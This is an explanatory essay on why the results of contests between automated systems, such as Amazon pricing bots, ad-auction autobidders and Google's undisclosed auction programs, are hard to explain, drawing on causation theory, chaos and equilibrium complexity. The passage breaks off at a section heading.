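# Contests between AI systems whose results no participant can explain

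## What it takes to explain the result of a contest between machines

Automated systems now compete in advertising auctions, on stock exchanges, in online shops and in negotiations. In these contests, two or more systems pursue conflicting goals, so what one gains, another system or a third party tends to lose. The participants are the competing programs, the people or firms that run them, and the venue, which may be an exchange, a platform or a court. When one program beats another, or when two together produce a result that neither owner wanted, the owners often cannot explain why. Whether anyone else could explain it depends on what kind of explanation the person asking wants.

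### The book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 classic of developmental biology, which was out of print. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies was listed at $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) wrote that he first took this for a joke. But both sellers, profnath and bordeebook, looked like sizeable, legitimate businesses with thousands of customer ratings.

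Eisen had no access to either seller's software, so he watched the page. On the first day bordeebook's copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. That was 1.270589 times profnath's price. By the next day both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million and were less than $5,000 apart. That evening bordeebook's price jumped again, to 1.270589 times profnath's. Two sellers setting prices by hand do not hit the same ratio twice to six decimal places. After more days of watching, Eisen saw that profnath reset its price once a day to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook reset its own to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

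Multiplying the two factors gives about 1.268, so every full round raised both prices by nearly 27 percent. Starting from the first day's price, the two formulas reproduce what Eisen saw:

| Move | Price by formula | Price on Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| bordeebook, first day | starting point | $2,198,177.95 |
| profnath (× 0.9983) | $2,194,441.05 | no record |
| bordeebook (× 1.270589) | $2,788,232.66 | nearly $2.8 million |
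| profnath (× 0.9983) | $2,783,492.66 | nearly $2.8 million |
| bordeebook (× 1.270589) | $3,536,675.16 | $3,536,675.57 |

The last line is off by 41 cents, a difference easily explained by rounding in the two factors. After ten rounds from the starting point, the calculated price is $23.7 million, which is where the price peaked on April 18. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97, still 1.270589 times profnath's. Without intervention, the same two rules would have brought the price back to its peak in about 51 rounds, or roughly seven weeks.

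### Four things people mean by an explanation

Eisen produced a replay, a step-by-step reconstruction from records of what each system did and what followed. The replay does not establish how the episode ended. In his post, Eisen wrote only that somebody noticed, and the news agency UPI (2011) reported his guess that an Amazon employee had corrected the prices by hand. The public prices are not enough to confirm or rule out that guess. A venue has the most obvious use for a replay, since it may have to decide whether a sale or a trade should stand.

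Attribution means identifying the action, rule or party that, if changed, would have changed the result, and saying how much of the result is due to it. A customer who had paid a million dollars for the book would want this in order to know whom to sue, and the operator of a pricing program wants it in order to know what to repair. A perfect replay does not provide attribution. In this case both sellers' formulas are known to several digits, but it is still unclear which seller drove the price up.

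A strategic explanation tells a person why one strategy beats another, in terms they can understand and reuse. Profnath's strategy is easy to understand, because a seller with a copy in stock may want to be slightly cheaper than everyone else. Bordeebook's is odder, because buyers can see the cheaper copy on the same page. Eisen's preferred guess was that bordeebook did not own the book and relied on its better customer ratings to attract an order. The extra 27 percent would then cover the cost of buying a copy elsewhere and passing it on. This is plausible, but prices alone cannot confirm it. Rivals have a strong interest in this kind of explanation. Eisen and the people he talked to soon started thinking about ways to exploit the two sellers, whose prices they could predict to the fifth digit.

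In an audit, an outsider checks whether a system or venue kept a stated rule. Suppose Amazon had forbidden anyone to list a new book at more than a hundred times the price of the cheapest used copy. Anyone viewing the page could have seen that both sellers were breaking the rule, without knowing their formulas or motives. Regulators often want an audit, and one is sometimes possible when nobody can supply the other three.

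### Attribution when both sides had a hand in it

Courts usually attribute an event to an act using the but-for test, under which the act is a cause if the event would not have happened without it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), Justice Neil Gorsuch described the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." An event can have several but-for causes, as in Gorsuch's example of a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn.

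The booksellers' case looks like that collision. Each pricing rule is a but-for cause of the spiral, because fixing either seller's price would have stopped it. With profnath's price fixed, bordeebook's would have settled 27 percent above it, and with bordeebook's fixed, profnath's would have settled just below it. But fixing a price is only one possible change. If profnath had undercut by 5 percent instead of 0.17 percent, the price would still have risen by about 21 percent a round, and only an undercut of more than 21 percent would have stopped the climb. The but-for test doesn't specify what should replace the rule being tested, and in a contest between two adaptive programs the result can depend heavily on which replacement the investigator chooses.

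The but-for test is also known to miss causes when each would have been enough on its own. In an invented example, buyers will take 1,000 shares of a stock at around its current price, and the price collapses if programs sell more than that within the same second. If two programs sell 600 shares each in that second, the buyers could have absorbed either sale alone, so both sales are but-for causes of the collapse. If the programs sell 1,200 shares each, either sale alone would have collapsed the price, so by the but-for test neither sale caused the collapse.

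Lawyers have long known the second case as two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, argue that letting both fire-setters off violates common sense, and that the error lies in treating "not necessary" as "contributed nothing." American courts have mostly made a narrow exception for such cases. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), which reached the U.S. Supreme Court, a man had sold heroin to a drug user who died with several drugs in his body. Two experts called the heroin a contributing factor, but neither could say that the user would have lived without it or that it alone would have killed him. The Court held that contributing was not enough and reversed a conviction that carried a twenty-year minimum sentence.

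Computer scientists have tried to repair the but-for test with the idea of an actual cause. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) allow an investigator to apply the test under a contingency, meaning with some other fact changed too. In the 1,200-share case, if the second program had not sold, the price would have collapsed only if the first program did. The first program's sale is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second program's.

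The hard part is deciding which contingencies to allow. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the stock example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's would have smashed the bottle a moment later. If the investigator may delete Suzy's throw, Billy's throw counts as a cause, although his rock never struck an intact bottle. The solution is to include in the model whose rock hit the bottle, and to rule out contingencies that ignore this.

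Something very similar happens on an exchange that processes orders one at a time. If one program's 1,200 shares arrived a millisecond earlier and used up all the buyers, that program corresponds to Suzy. If the record gives times only to the second, nobody can tell which program corresponds to Suzy and which to Billy. Timing records matter even more when there is feedback. Halpern and Pearl's basic models do not permit loops, and the two book prices formed a loop because each depended on the other. Giving every event a time removes the loop, since Tuesday's price then depends on Monday's and never on itself, but this requires a record of when each event happened.

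Even with a good record, the verdict can vary with the definition of cause and the model. Halpern's later definition is stricter because it lets an investigator hold other facts at their actual values but not change them. Under that definition, neither 1,200-share sale is a cause by itself; the two together are the cause, and each is part of it. Halpern sees some merit in both this answer and the earlier definition's, and knows of no convincing argument that any one definition is right. Halpern and Pearl also insist that a causal claim holds only relative to a model, which reflects someone's choice of what to include. They consider this an advantage because people can then argue about which model fits the facts better, as they often do in court.

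None of this measures how much each party contributed to the result. The usual measure is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. To calculate it, one adds the parties one at a time in some order, notes how much each changes the result, and averages each party's changes over all possible orders. With 600 shares each, the first program added changes nothing and the second causes the collapse, so the second gets all the blame. With 1,200 each, the first causes the collapse and the second adds nothing. Each program comes first in half the orders, so in both cases each gets half the blame.

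That answer will suit an injured investor who wants to divide a bill between two defendants, but it is much less useful to an engineer. Restraining either program prevents the next collapse at 600 shares, while at 1,200 both must be restrained. The but-for test shows this difference and the Shapley value does not, so it makes sense to report both. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility also shows it, by counting how many other things would have to change before the act became decisive, which is none at 600 shares and one at 1,200. The overview *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) cautions that such numbers may mean little in themselves and serve mainly to rank causes.

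The shares need not come out equal. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, take two self-driving vehicles that meet at a snowy junction. If neither brakes, they crash for certain. If the first vehicle brakes, it still fails to stop with probability 0.2, and the second fails with probability 0.6, so even when both brake they crash with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Suppose neither braked. If only the second had done so, the chance of a crash would have been 0.6; if only the first had, 0.2. The first vehicle's share is the average of what its failure to brake added in each order of arrival:

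½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

The same sum for the second vehicle is ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that the snow would have caused anyway. The vehicle with the better grip is more responsible because it could have done more to prevent the crash.

Mu and Najib needed a baseline for what a party would have done otherwise, and they assumed it would have acted to make the crash as unlikely as possible. This is reasonable for a collision, which nobody wants, but it fits a contest badly, because one side is often trying to make the other lose. A trading program's owner has no duty to try to keep its rivals solvent. The baseline for a contest has to come from somewhere else, such as a rule of the venue, a legal duty or the program's own past behaviour, and each of these can give different shares. A court that also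 wants to count fault can weight the shares. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) shows that a weighted Shapley value matches the two steps proposed in American tort doctrine, which are to divide damages first by causation and then by responsibility.

### When nobody wrote the rule down

The booksellers' programs were easy to describe because each used a single multiplication. A system's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, and many newer systems learn their policies. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. In self-play, it does this against copies of itself. The learned policy is usually stored in a neural network as a very large set of numbers, with no written rule such as "undercut by 0.17 percent."

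A contest involving a trained network can still be replayed if somebody kept the network, its inputs and any random numbers it drew. Attribution becomes easier in one respect, because an investigator can run the network again with one input altered, which no court can do with a human trader. The effect of replacing the whole policy is harder to work out, because an opponent that learned by playing against the original would have learned something different against the replacement. Strategic explanation is affected most, because someone facing a trained network has to infer its strategy from its behavior, often over thousands of games, whereas Eisen got from two numbers to two plausible motives in a few paragraphs. An audit may need no change, because a price cap is as easy to check against a network's prices as against a formula's.

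Game theory can sometimes help explain a result without anyone reading the policy. An equilibrium is a state in which no participant can do better by changing only its own strategy or setting. If two programs have reached one, that helps explain why neither moves away from it. It doesn't explain how they got there, or why they reached that equilibrium when the game has several, as when all drivers could keep left or all could keep right. Two programs may also never reach an equilibrium. The booksellers had not, because at $23 million either could have done better by dropping to a price that somebody would pay.

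"Nobody can explain it" is therefore a claim to test, and usually a vague one. For a day or so it would have seemed true of the fly book, until an outsider with no source code worked the prices out. Eisen did have an easy case, with two sellers, fixed formulas and public prices, and he thought that a spiral among more sellers might have been harder to take apart. In other contests the claim may well hold. But a person who makes it could mean that nobody has tried, that a company is keeping the records secret, that no records exist, or that the records are complete and still make no sense to anyone, and the remedy is different each time. It helps to ask about a particular contest:

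- What did anyone record, and who holds the record?
- Which action, rule or party, if changed, would have changed the result, and what did the investigator put in its place?
- Can anyone say why the winning strategy won, in terms that another player could use?
- Can an outsider check that the participants kept the rules, and does that check depend on any of the other answers?

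## Automated bidders in advertising auctions

When someone loads a web page or types a search, the platform may auction the advertising space. A single advertiser can take part in millions of these auctions a day, each over in milliseconds (Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian, *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies*, 2026), so people no longer choose the individual bids. The advertiser instead gives an instruction to an autobidder, a program that bids on its behalf. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical instruction, which is to get as many clicks as possible while spending no more than $1,000 a day, $2 a click on average and $10 on any one click. Most large platforms offer their own autobidder, so the rivals in an auction may all be running the same program with different instructions.

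### One number for every bid

The program starts by estimating how much each ad slot is worth to its advertiser, for instance from the chance that this particular user will click and then buy. It multiplies all of these values by a single number, its multiplier, and submits the results as bids. A program with a budget keeps its multiplier at or below 1 and lowers it when the money is going too fast, which the industry calls pacing. A program with a return target, say one sale for every $2 spent, works with multipliers of 1 and above. (Researchers rescale the values so that any such target becomes one dollar of value for each dollar paid.)

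An autobidder with a return target can gain by bidding more than an ad is worth, which would be a mistake for most bidders. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so a bidder who wants to keep the difference between value and price does best by bidding exactly its value. An autobidder with a return target can instead spend that difference on more ads. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a program that bids its true values wins two ads worth 8 in total and pays 7. If it scales its bids up by a factor of 7/6, it also wins a third ad, worth 7, at a price of 8. It then pays 15 for ads worth 15, which exactly meets its target and gives it nearly twice the value.

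The program is therefore looking for the highest multiplier that still meets the target. Let u(m) be its surplus, meaning the value of the ads it wins minus what it pays for them. Paes Leme and colleagues, all five of them at Google, study a very simple rule for adjusting the multiplier m over time:

dm/dt = u(m)

The multiplier rises by the amount of any surplus and falls by the amount of any deficit, so its net change over a period T equals the total surplus. If the multiplier stays between 0 and some ceiling M, average overspending over the period is at most M/T, even if the multiplier never settles.

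Finding the right multiplier is hard because the rivals are adjusting theirs too. The winner pays a rival's bid, which is the rival's multiplier times the rival's value, so each program's surplus depends on everyone's multipliers. Whenever one program adjusts its multiplier, the right multiplier for the others changes. The booksellers' price spiral had the same kind of loop, but with two fixed formulas instead of two adjusting ones.

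### Two bidders, two ads

*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem to a market with two bidders and two ads. Bidder A values the first ad at 2 and the second at 1, and bidder B values them the other way round. Suppose both have the same multiplier m. On the first ad A bids 2m and B bids m, so A wins and pays m. A's surplus is 2 − m, and by symmetry so is B's.

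Real programs adjust in steps, so the researchers use a step-by-step version of the rule, in which m becomes m·exp(η(2 − m)) after each round. The learning rate η sets how strongly the program reacts to its surplus. Starting from m = 1, the formula gives:

| Round | η = 0.9 | η = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 3 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 3 | 1.85 |
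| 4 | 1.78 | 1 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 2.17 | 3 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 1.86 | 1 | 3.34 |

In all three columns, m = 2 is a resting point, where each bidder pays exactly what its ad is worth. Close to that point, each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 2η. At η = 0.9 this factor is −0.8, so the multiplier overshoots by a little less each time and settles at 2. Above η = 1 the overshoot grows, and at η = ln 3 the multiplier alternates between 1 and 3 forever. At η = 1.5 it changes with no visible pattern. Starting at 1.01 instead of 1 then gives a multiplier of 4.11 after eleven rounds, compared with 2.84 in the original run.

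That last behaviour is chaos, in which a system follows a fixed rule but tiny differences at the start grow until long-range prediction fails. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* supports this with a plot at η = 1.5. Its proof for this market begins at η = ln 5, about 1.61, where some multipliers repeat every three rounds. By a theorem that Li and Yorke published in 1975, such a rule must also have cycles of every other length, and uncountably many starting points whose paths keep coming arbitrarily close together and separating again. These starting points can be so rare that a random start would never hit one. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore show that the rule is the same as the Ricker model, an old model of fish stocks, for which mathematicians had already proved chaos in a stronger sense that includes sensitivity to the start.

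If the bidders start equal, A wins the first ad and B the second in every round, whatever η is, because 2m is always more than m. Only the price is erratic. In the right-hand column, each bidder pays 4.48 for an ad worth 2 and then gets the next one for 0.11. But the payments must average 2 in the long run, because each round changes the logarithm of m by η(2 − m) and m stays within bounds. In the researchers' simulations, the average revenue from the two bidders settles at 4, as in the calm case.

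This chaos is also easy to remove. Bidding below value never helps a program with a return target, so a sensible designer would forbid multipliers below 1. With that floor, the η = 1.5 run alternates between 1 and 4.48. A program that adds η(2 − m) to its multiplier, instead of multiplying as the original rule does, also showed no chaos in this market. The proof for this market requires the two bidders to start with exactly equal multipliers, a condition the researchers call brittle.

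Paes Leme and colleagues found a different problem in the same market when the multipliers start unequal and follow the smooth rule dm/dt = u(m). As long as each bidder holds its preferred ad, A's surplus is 2 minus B's multiplier and B's is 2 minus A's. The bidder with the higher multiplier has the larger surplus, so its lead grows by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time. The market ends up with one multiplier at 2 and the other at 1. At that point, if ties are broken in its favor, the leader can take both ads, which are worth 3 to it and cost 3, and the other bidder gets nothing.

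Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two bidders under the smooth rule always settle rather than behave chaotically, provided each ad is a negligible part of the whole and the multipliers stay bounded. But the winner can depend on a difference in starting multipliers that nobody would think worth recording. An advertiser may find it harder to learn why it lost in this market than in the chaotic one.

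### From cycles to chaos

With three bidders, the smooth rule may never settle. In one market that Paes Leme and colleagues built, each of three ads has one bidder who values it at 2 and another who values it at 1, and the lower bidder sets the price. Bidder 1 sets the price for bidder 2, bidder 2 for bidder 3, and bidder 3 for bidder 1. If bidder 1 bids more aggressively, bidder 2 pays more and cuts back. Bidder 3 then pays less and bids more, so bidder 1 pays more and cuts back, and the same changes follow in the opposite direction. In simulations, the multipliers fell into the same repeating cycle from three random starts.

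The idea came from synthetic biology, where three genes that suppress one another in a ring produce similar oscillations. With five bidders in a ring, the multipliers also oscillated, while with four they settled into alternating high and low values. When the researchers linked nine bidders in three rings, the motion became quasiperiodic. It combined two rhythms whose periods have an irrational ratio, so it never repeated exactly but stayed regular enough to forecast.

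Anagnostides and colleagues wanted to know whether the smooth rule could go further and produce chaos. Proving chaos in continuous time is notoriously difficult, and it took decades for the best-known chaotic system, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's. So they designed a market that imitates Chua's circuit, which was already known to be chaotic. It is a small electronic circuit with one nonlinear component, and its voltages wander endlessly between two loops. Two voltages and a current describe the circuit's state, and the market represents them with three autobidders' multipliers.

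The main obstacle was that second-price bidders mostly push each other down: when one raises its multiplier, the others pay more and cut back. In the circuit, some quantities need to push others up. The researchers gave each of the three bidders a partner, whose multiplier p follows the rule

dp/dt = λ(3 − m − p)

With a large λ, p quickly approaches 3 − m and stays there. When the original multiplier rises, the partner's falls, so a bidder whose price depends on the partner pays less and bids more. To copy the nonlinear component, the researchers added many small ads with reserve prices (minimum prices set by the seller), spaced so that the bidder's surplus follows the required curve.

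They prove that such a market can match the circuit's rates of change to any desired accuracy. It can do the same for any system whose variables stay bounded under small disturbances and whose nonlinear terms each involve only one variable. Lorenz's system is not in this class. The multipliers used in the imitation stay between 1.1 and 1.9, so a floor at 1 makes no difference. They also change continuously rather than in steps, so a lower learning rate can't help either.

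Two systems with nearly identical rates of change can still behave differently in the long run, so matching the circuit's rates does not by itself make the imitation chaotic. In 1997 Zbigniew Galias gave a computer-assisted proof that the circuit itself is chaotic, based on how it stretches and folds certain regions. Anagnostides and colleagues supported the last step numerically, by checking that their imitation does the same when λ is large enough. They did not repeat the interval arithmetic, the strict tracking of rounding errors, that made Galias's calculation a proof.

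They also estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearly identical paths separate. They ran a second copy of the market a hundred-millionth away from the first, measured the distance between them every half unit of time, and moved the copy back to its original distance after each measurement. The exponent was about 0.142, and a positive value in a bounded system is the usual working test for chaos. An initial error grows on average like exp(0.142t), so an error of one millionth reaches order one after ln(1,000,000)/0.142, or about 97 units of time. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would add only another 49 units. The length of a unit in hours depends on how quickly the programs adjust.

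All of these markets use second-price auctions. Paes Leme and colleagues also proved that if the winner pays its own bid, the same adjustment rule always brings every multiplier to 1. In one of their simulated markets, making the winner's own bid about 15 percent of the price was enough. First-price auctions now dominate the exchanges for display ads, according to Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues. Afiouni and Kroer (2026), in *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets*, name LinkedIn and X among the platforms that run second-price auctions with pacing. Switching to first-price auctions does not fully solve the problem, because the first-price result assumes programs that mechanically follow a return target. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues found that when bidders instead choose their multipliers to maximise profit, some first-price markets have no equilibrium, even with two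 bidders and two items.

### How hard it is to find the resting point

Calculating the equilibrium at which the market should settle, without following the dynamics, may be impractical. Chen, Kroer and Kumar (2021) proved in *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete when bidders have budgets, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases.

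PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but the proof that one exists gives no quick way to find it. The search is like walking through a building where no room has more than two doors. A visitor who starts in a room with one door and never turns back must eventually reach another room with one door, because the path can't branch or run back into itself. But the building may have more rooms than any computer could visit. The best-known problem in the class is finding an equilibrium of a two-player game. This problem is "complete", meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for the entire class, and nobody has found one.

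Simple budget programs therefore probably can't reach equilibrium quickly in every market. If they could, running them would be a fast way to find an equilibrium, and no fast method is known. Researchers conjectured in 2007 that one of these programs would always reach equilibrium quickly, but Chen and colleagues refuted this under the standard assumption that PPAD problems have no fast solution.

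Return targets are worse in one respect, because the equilibrium multipliers can be irrational numbers, which cannot be written exactly as a fraction or a finite decimal. Finding such an equilibrium exactly belongs to a class of problems called FIXP. These problems involve finding a fixed point, an input that a formula returns unchanged, when the formula combines addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, minimum and maximum. Finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is a standard example. *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (Huang, Liu and Yan, 2026) proved that finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete for return targets in second-price auctions, and also for throttling, in which a program keeps its bids fixed and sits out a random share of the auctions to save money.

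Finding an equilibrium can be hard even in ordinary-looking markets. Huang and colleagues show this for bidders with return targets, in markets where each ad interests at most two bidders and each bidder is interested in at most four ads. The number of separate auctions isn't a reliable guide to the difficulty either. When bidders have budgets and the number of goods is fixed, an algorithm in *Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions with Few Goods* (2026) finds an equilibrium in reasonable time. But *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (Hansen, Li and Nie, 2026) shows that when a shop enters many products into one ranking, finding even a very rough approximation is PPAD-hard within a single auction.

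An analyst who finds an equilibrium may still not know whether it is a good one. In *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) consider markets with return targets. Every equilibrium in these markets delivers at least half of the maximum possible welfare, which is the total value that the advertisers receive. Deciding whether any equilibrium does even slightly better than half is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. This is true even in markets where finding an equilibrium is trivial.

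### Does this make the results unexplainable?

Chaos makes a contest between autobidders hard to predict, but an investigator can still explain the result if the platform logs every multiplier. In the η = 1.5 market, for example, the investigator can take the 3.34 of round 6, apply the rule, get 0.45 and compare it with the log for round 7. Errors don't build up, because every check starts from a recorded number. Chaos makes keeping the full log more important, because somebody who kept only the opening multipliers and reran the contest on another machine could well fail to reproduce it, since the two machines might round differently.

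Chaos in this market does more harm to attribution. Changing one early multiplier by a hundredth changes all later prices, so nearly every early event is a but-for cause of nearly every later one, and the but-for test is no use for singling out individual bids. The test works much better on the rule. With η at 0.9 the swings die out from any equal start, and with a floor at 1 they shrink to a simple alternation. A program that reacts too strongly to its own surplus will overshoot, which is a good strategic explanation for this market and one that any engineer could reuse.

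No such one-line account covers the imitation of Chua's circuit, although its designers can say what every part is for. But they built it to be chaotic, so it shows that such a market can exist, not how common such markets are. The hardness results are similarly limited because they concern the worst case, and they apply only to finding an equilibrium. Checking whether a proposed set of multipliers and way of splitting tied ads is an equilibrium, at least to a given precision, only requires adding up what each bidder wins and pays. The hardness matters more for counterfactuals, because a platform that wants to know where the market would settle under a different reserve price may have no practical way to calculate it.

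Afiouni and Kroer offer a possible reason why pacing seems to work well in practice despite the hardness. When a rival raises its bids, an advertiser pays more for the ads it still wins, but it also loses some that it had won narrowly, which lowers its spending. If those losses offset more than half of the price increase for every bidder, across the whole range of multipliers, then a market with budgets has exactly one equilibrium, and the usual adjustment rules reach it if their steps are small enough. Having enough comparable rivals for each type of ad is sufficient to meet this condition. The risk arises when an advertiser wins by a wide margin and much weaker rivals set its price. This happens in the two-ad market, although its bidders have return targets instead of budgets. Each winner there bids twice as much as its rival, so a small change in bids changes the price but not who wins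 the ad.

Some guarantees hold even if the bidders never reach an equilibrium. Lucier and colleagues designed an autobidder that handles both a budget and a return target. They proved that if every advertiser uses it, expected liquid welfare is at least half of the best possible, apart from an error that becomes negligible over many rounds. Liquid welfare is the total of the most each advertiser would have been willing to pay for what it got, so an advertiser's budget caps its contribution.

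A simplified version of the argument ignores budgets and assumes that every bidder bids at least its value. Suppose the best allocation would give an ad to a bidder who lost it. That bidder bid at least what the ad was worth to it, so the winner paid at least that much. Total payments are therefore at least as large as the value that losing bidders would have received from such ads in the best allocation. Since every bidder meets its return target, total payments are also no more than the total value received. The best possible value is then at most twice the actual value, whether or not the multipliers settle. In Lucier and colleagues' simulations they sometimes didn't, and the program still did well.

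The guarantee applies only to a particular program that takes small steps. Anagnostides and colleagues simulated a different rule with a high learning rate, for a single autobidder facing reserve prices, and in the chaotic range both average welfare and average revenue fell far below their equilibrium level. Half of the possible welfare is also a low floor for an industry with more than a trillion dollars a year in spending. The guarantee also covers only total welfare, not how it is divided among advertisers. When one bidder takes both ads in the two-ad market, welfare is 3 out of a possible 4, well above half, but the other advertiser gets nothing.

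### What the advertiser sees

In current campaigns, according to *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026), the advertiser enters a budget or a target return on ad spend, and the platform's program turns it into bids in real time. The advertiser gets mostly totals back. Paes Leme and colleagues suggest that return targets are so popular partly because advertisers can see their total spending and total conversions (sales or other results they care about), so they can check whether the program hit the target. Checking whether it bid as well as possible is much harder, because they would have to know what every alternative bid would have won and cost. Lucier and colleagues note that platforms don't always give enough feedback to work out which ads would have appeared under a different bid. Even with that feedback, it is hard to estimate which of those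 ads users would have clicked.

Advertisers who see only totals can check whether their return target was met, but little else. In the two-ad market, an advertiser with monthly totals could not tell η = 0.9 from η = 1.5, since it gets the same ads for nearly the same money. If its rival took both ads, it would see no spending and no conversions, and its return target would technically be met. The platform holds the records that could explain the loss, especially rivals' bids and everyone's multipliers. It also controls the auction rules, which Google changed through secret programs that came to light in court.

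## Google's undisclosed auction programs and what a court brought to light

A banner ad on a news site usually passes through three programs. The publisher's ad server decides which ad fills the space, an exchange runs the auction, and a buying tool bids for the advertiser. Google owns a leading product at every stage. Its ad server is DFP, its exchange is AdX, and its two main buying tools are Google Ads (formerly AdWords), for businesses of any size, and DV360, for big advertisers. In a 2016 email that became a trial exhibit, the Google executive Jonathan Bellack compared this arrangement to one where "Goldman or Citibank owned the NYSE."

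Advertisers want to buy ad space at a low price and publishers want to sell it at a high one, so their tools work against each other even when one company runs both. From 2013, Google added programs that changed bids, minimum prices and fees from one auction to the next, while its customers saw little more than the amounts they paid or received. Most of what outsiders now know about these programs comes from lawsuits. Texas and other states sued Google in December 2020, and the US Justice Department and another group of states followed in January 2023. The second case went to trial in Virginia in 2024.

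### Floors that follow the bid

Until 2019 AdX ran second-price auctions with a floor, or reserve price. The winner paid the next-highest bid or the floor, whichever was higher. Buyers can safely bid their true value in this format as long as the floor does not depend on their own bids. Reserve price optimization, which Google introduced in 2015, broke that condition. According to the Texas complaint, the program used each buyer's past bids to set a floor for that buyer alone. A buyer who regularly bid far more than anyone else then paid more for the same ads. Publishers gained, and so did Google, whose exchange normally kept 20 percent of the price. Google announced the feature in 2016 as "optimized pricing."

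Some rival exchanges were also charging more than a true second price. In 2017, DV360, Google's buying tool for advertisers, began using a program called Project Poirot. It used the results of DV360's bids on each outside exchange to estimate whether lower bids would have left advertisers better off, and cut bids on the exchanges where they would have. This practice is called bid shading. Advertisers paid less per ad, while the outside exchanges lost revenue. AdX also gained, because DV360 kept sending it full bids for space that the other exchanges were trying to sell.

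A hypothetical auction shows how a floor and a shading program interact. One buyer values an ad at 10 and bids 10, and the next-highest bid is 4. The exchange keeps 20 percent of what the buyer pays.

| | Honest second-price auction | Floor at 90% of the top bid | Same floor, bid lowered to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 4.00 | 9.00 | 6.30 |
| Buyer's gain | 6.00 | 1.00 | 3.70 |
| Exchange's fee | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.26 |
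| Publisher's income | 3.20 | 7.20 | 5.04 |

The same buyer wins in all three columns, and only the division of the 10 changes. The buyer could do even better by bidding 4.44, since 90 percent of that is about 4, the honest price. But it does not know the next bid, and a bid of 3.90 would lose. The exchange could respond to the shading by raising its floor to 95 percent of the top bid, and at 100 percent it would be running a first-price auction. AdX openly switched to first-price auctions in 2019, and sensible buyers shade their bids in such auctions.

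### Money moved between auctions

Dynamic revenue share, which began in 2014, let AdX cut its fee to win an auction. Many publishers had begun to use header bidding, in which a web page collects offers from several exchanges before it calls DFP. DFP passed the best of these offers to AdX as the price to beat, an advantage known as Last Look. If a rival exchange's offer would leave the publisher with 8.50 and the highest bid on AdX was 10, AdX could pay only 8 after its normal fee and would lose. With dynamic revenue share, it could cut its fee to 1.49, pay the publisher 8.51 and win.

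At first AdX only lowered its fee. A later version of the program recovered the money by keeping more than 20 percent on sales that AdX could win easily. For example, AdX might keep only 1.49 from a sale at 10 to beat a rival offering the publisher 8.50. If it then keeps 2.51 from its next sale at 10, its average fee over the two sales is exactly 20 percent. The publisher receives 16.00 in total. Without the program it would have received 8.50 from the rival and 8.00 from AdX, or 16.50. AdX's fees have doubled from 2 to 4 and the rival has lost a sale, but the publisher's statement shows the usual 20 percent.

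Project Bernanke, which began in 2013, similarly altered the bids that Google Ads collected from its advertisers. Leaving fees aside, suppose two of those advertisers bid 10 and 8 for an ad, and an outside buyer bids 5. Google Ads used to send both of its bids to AdX, so the price was 8. Under Bernanke, it could withhold the bid of 8. The publisher then received 5, while Google Ads still charged the winning advertiser 8 and put the other 3 into a pool.

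Google Ads spent the pool on auctions it would otherwise have lost. Say its best advertiser bids 6 for another ad slot and an outside buyer bids 7. Google Ads raises the 6 to 8, wins at a price of 7, charges its advertiser 6 and takes the missing 1 from the pool. The second publisher gets 7 instead of the 6 the outside buyer would have paid. In this example, every unit that leaves the pool goes to a publisher, so if Google Ads spends the whole pool, publishers as a group break even. The first publisher loses money, and the outside buyer loses a slot it valued more than the winning advertiser did. A later version pooled the money across publishers, so one publisher's losses could pay for another's gains. Google earned fees on more sales, and an internal presentation from 2013 projected $230 million in revenue from the program.

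### What each side could work out alone

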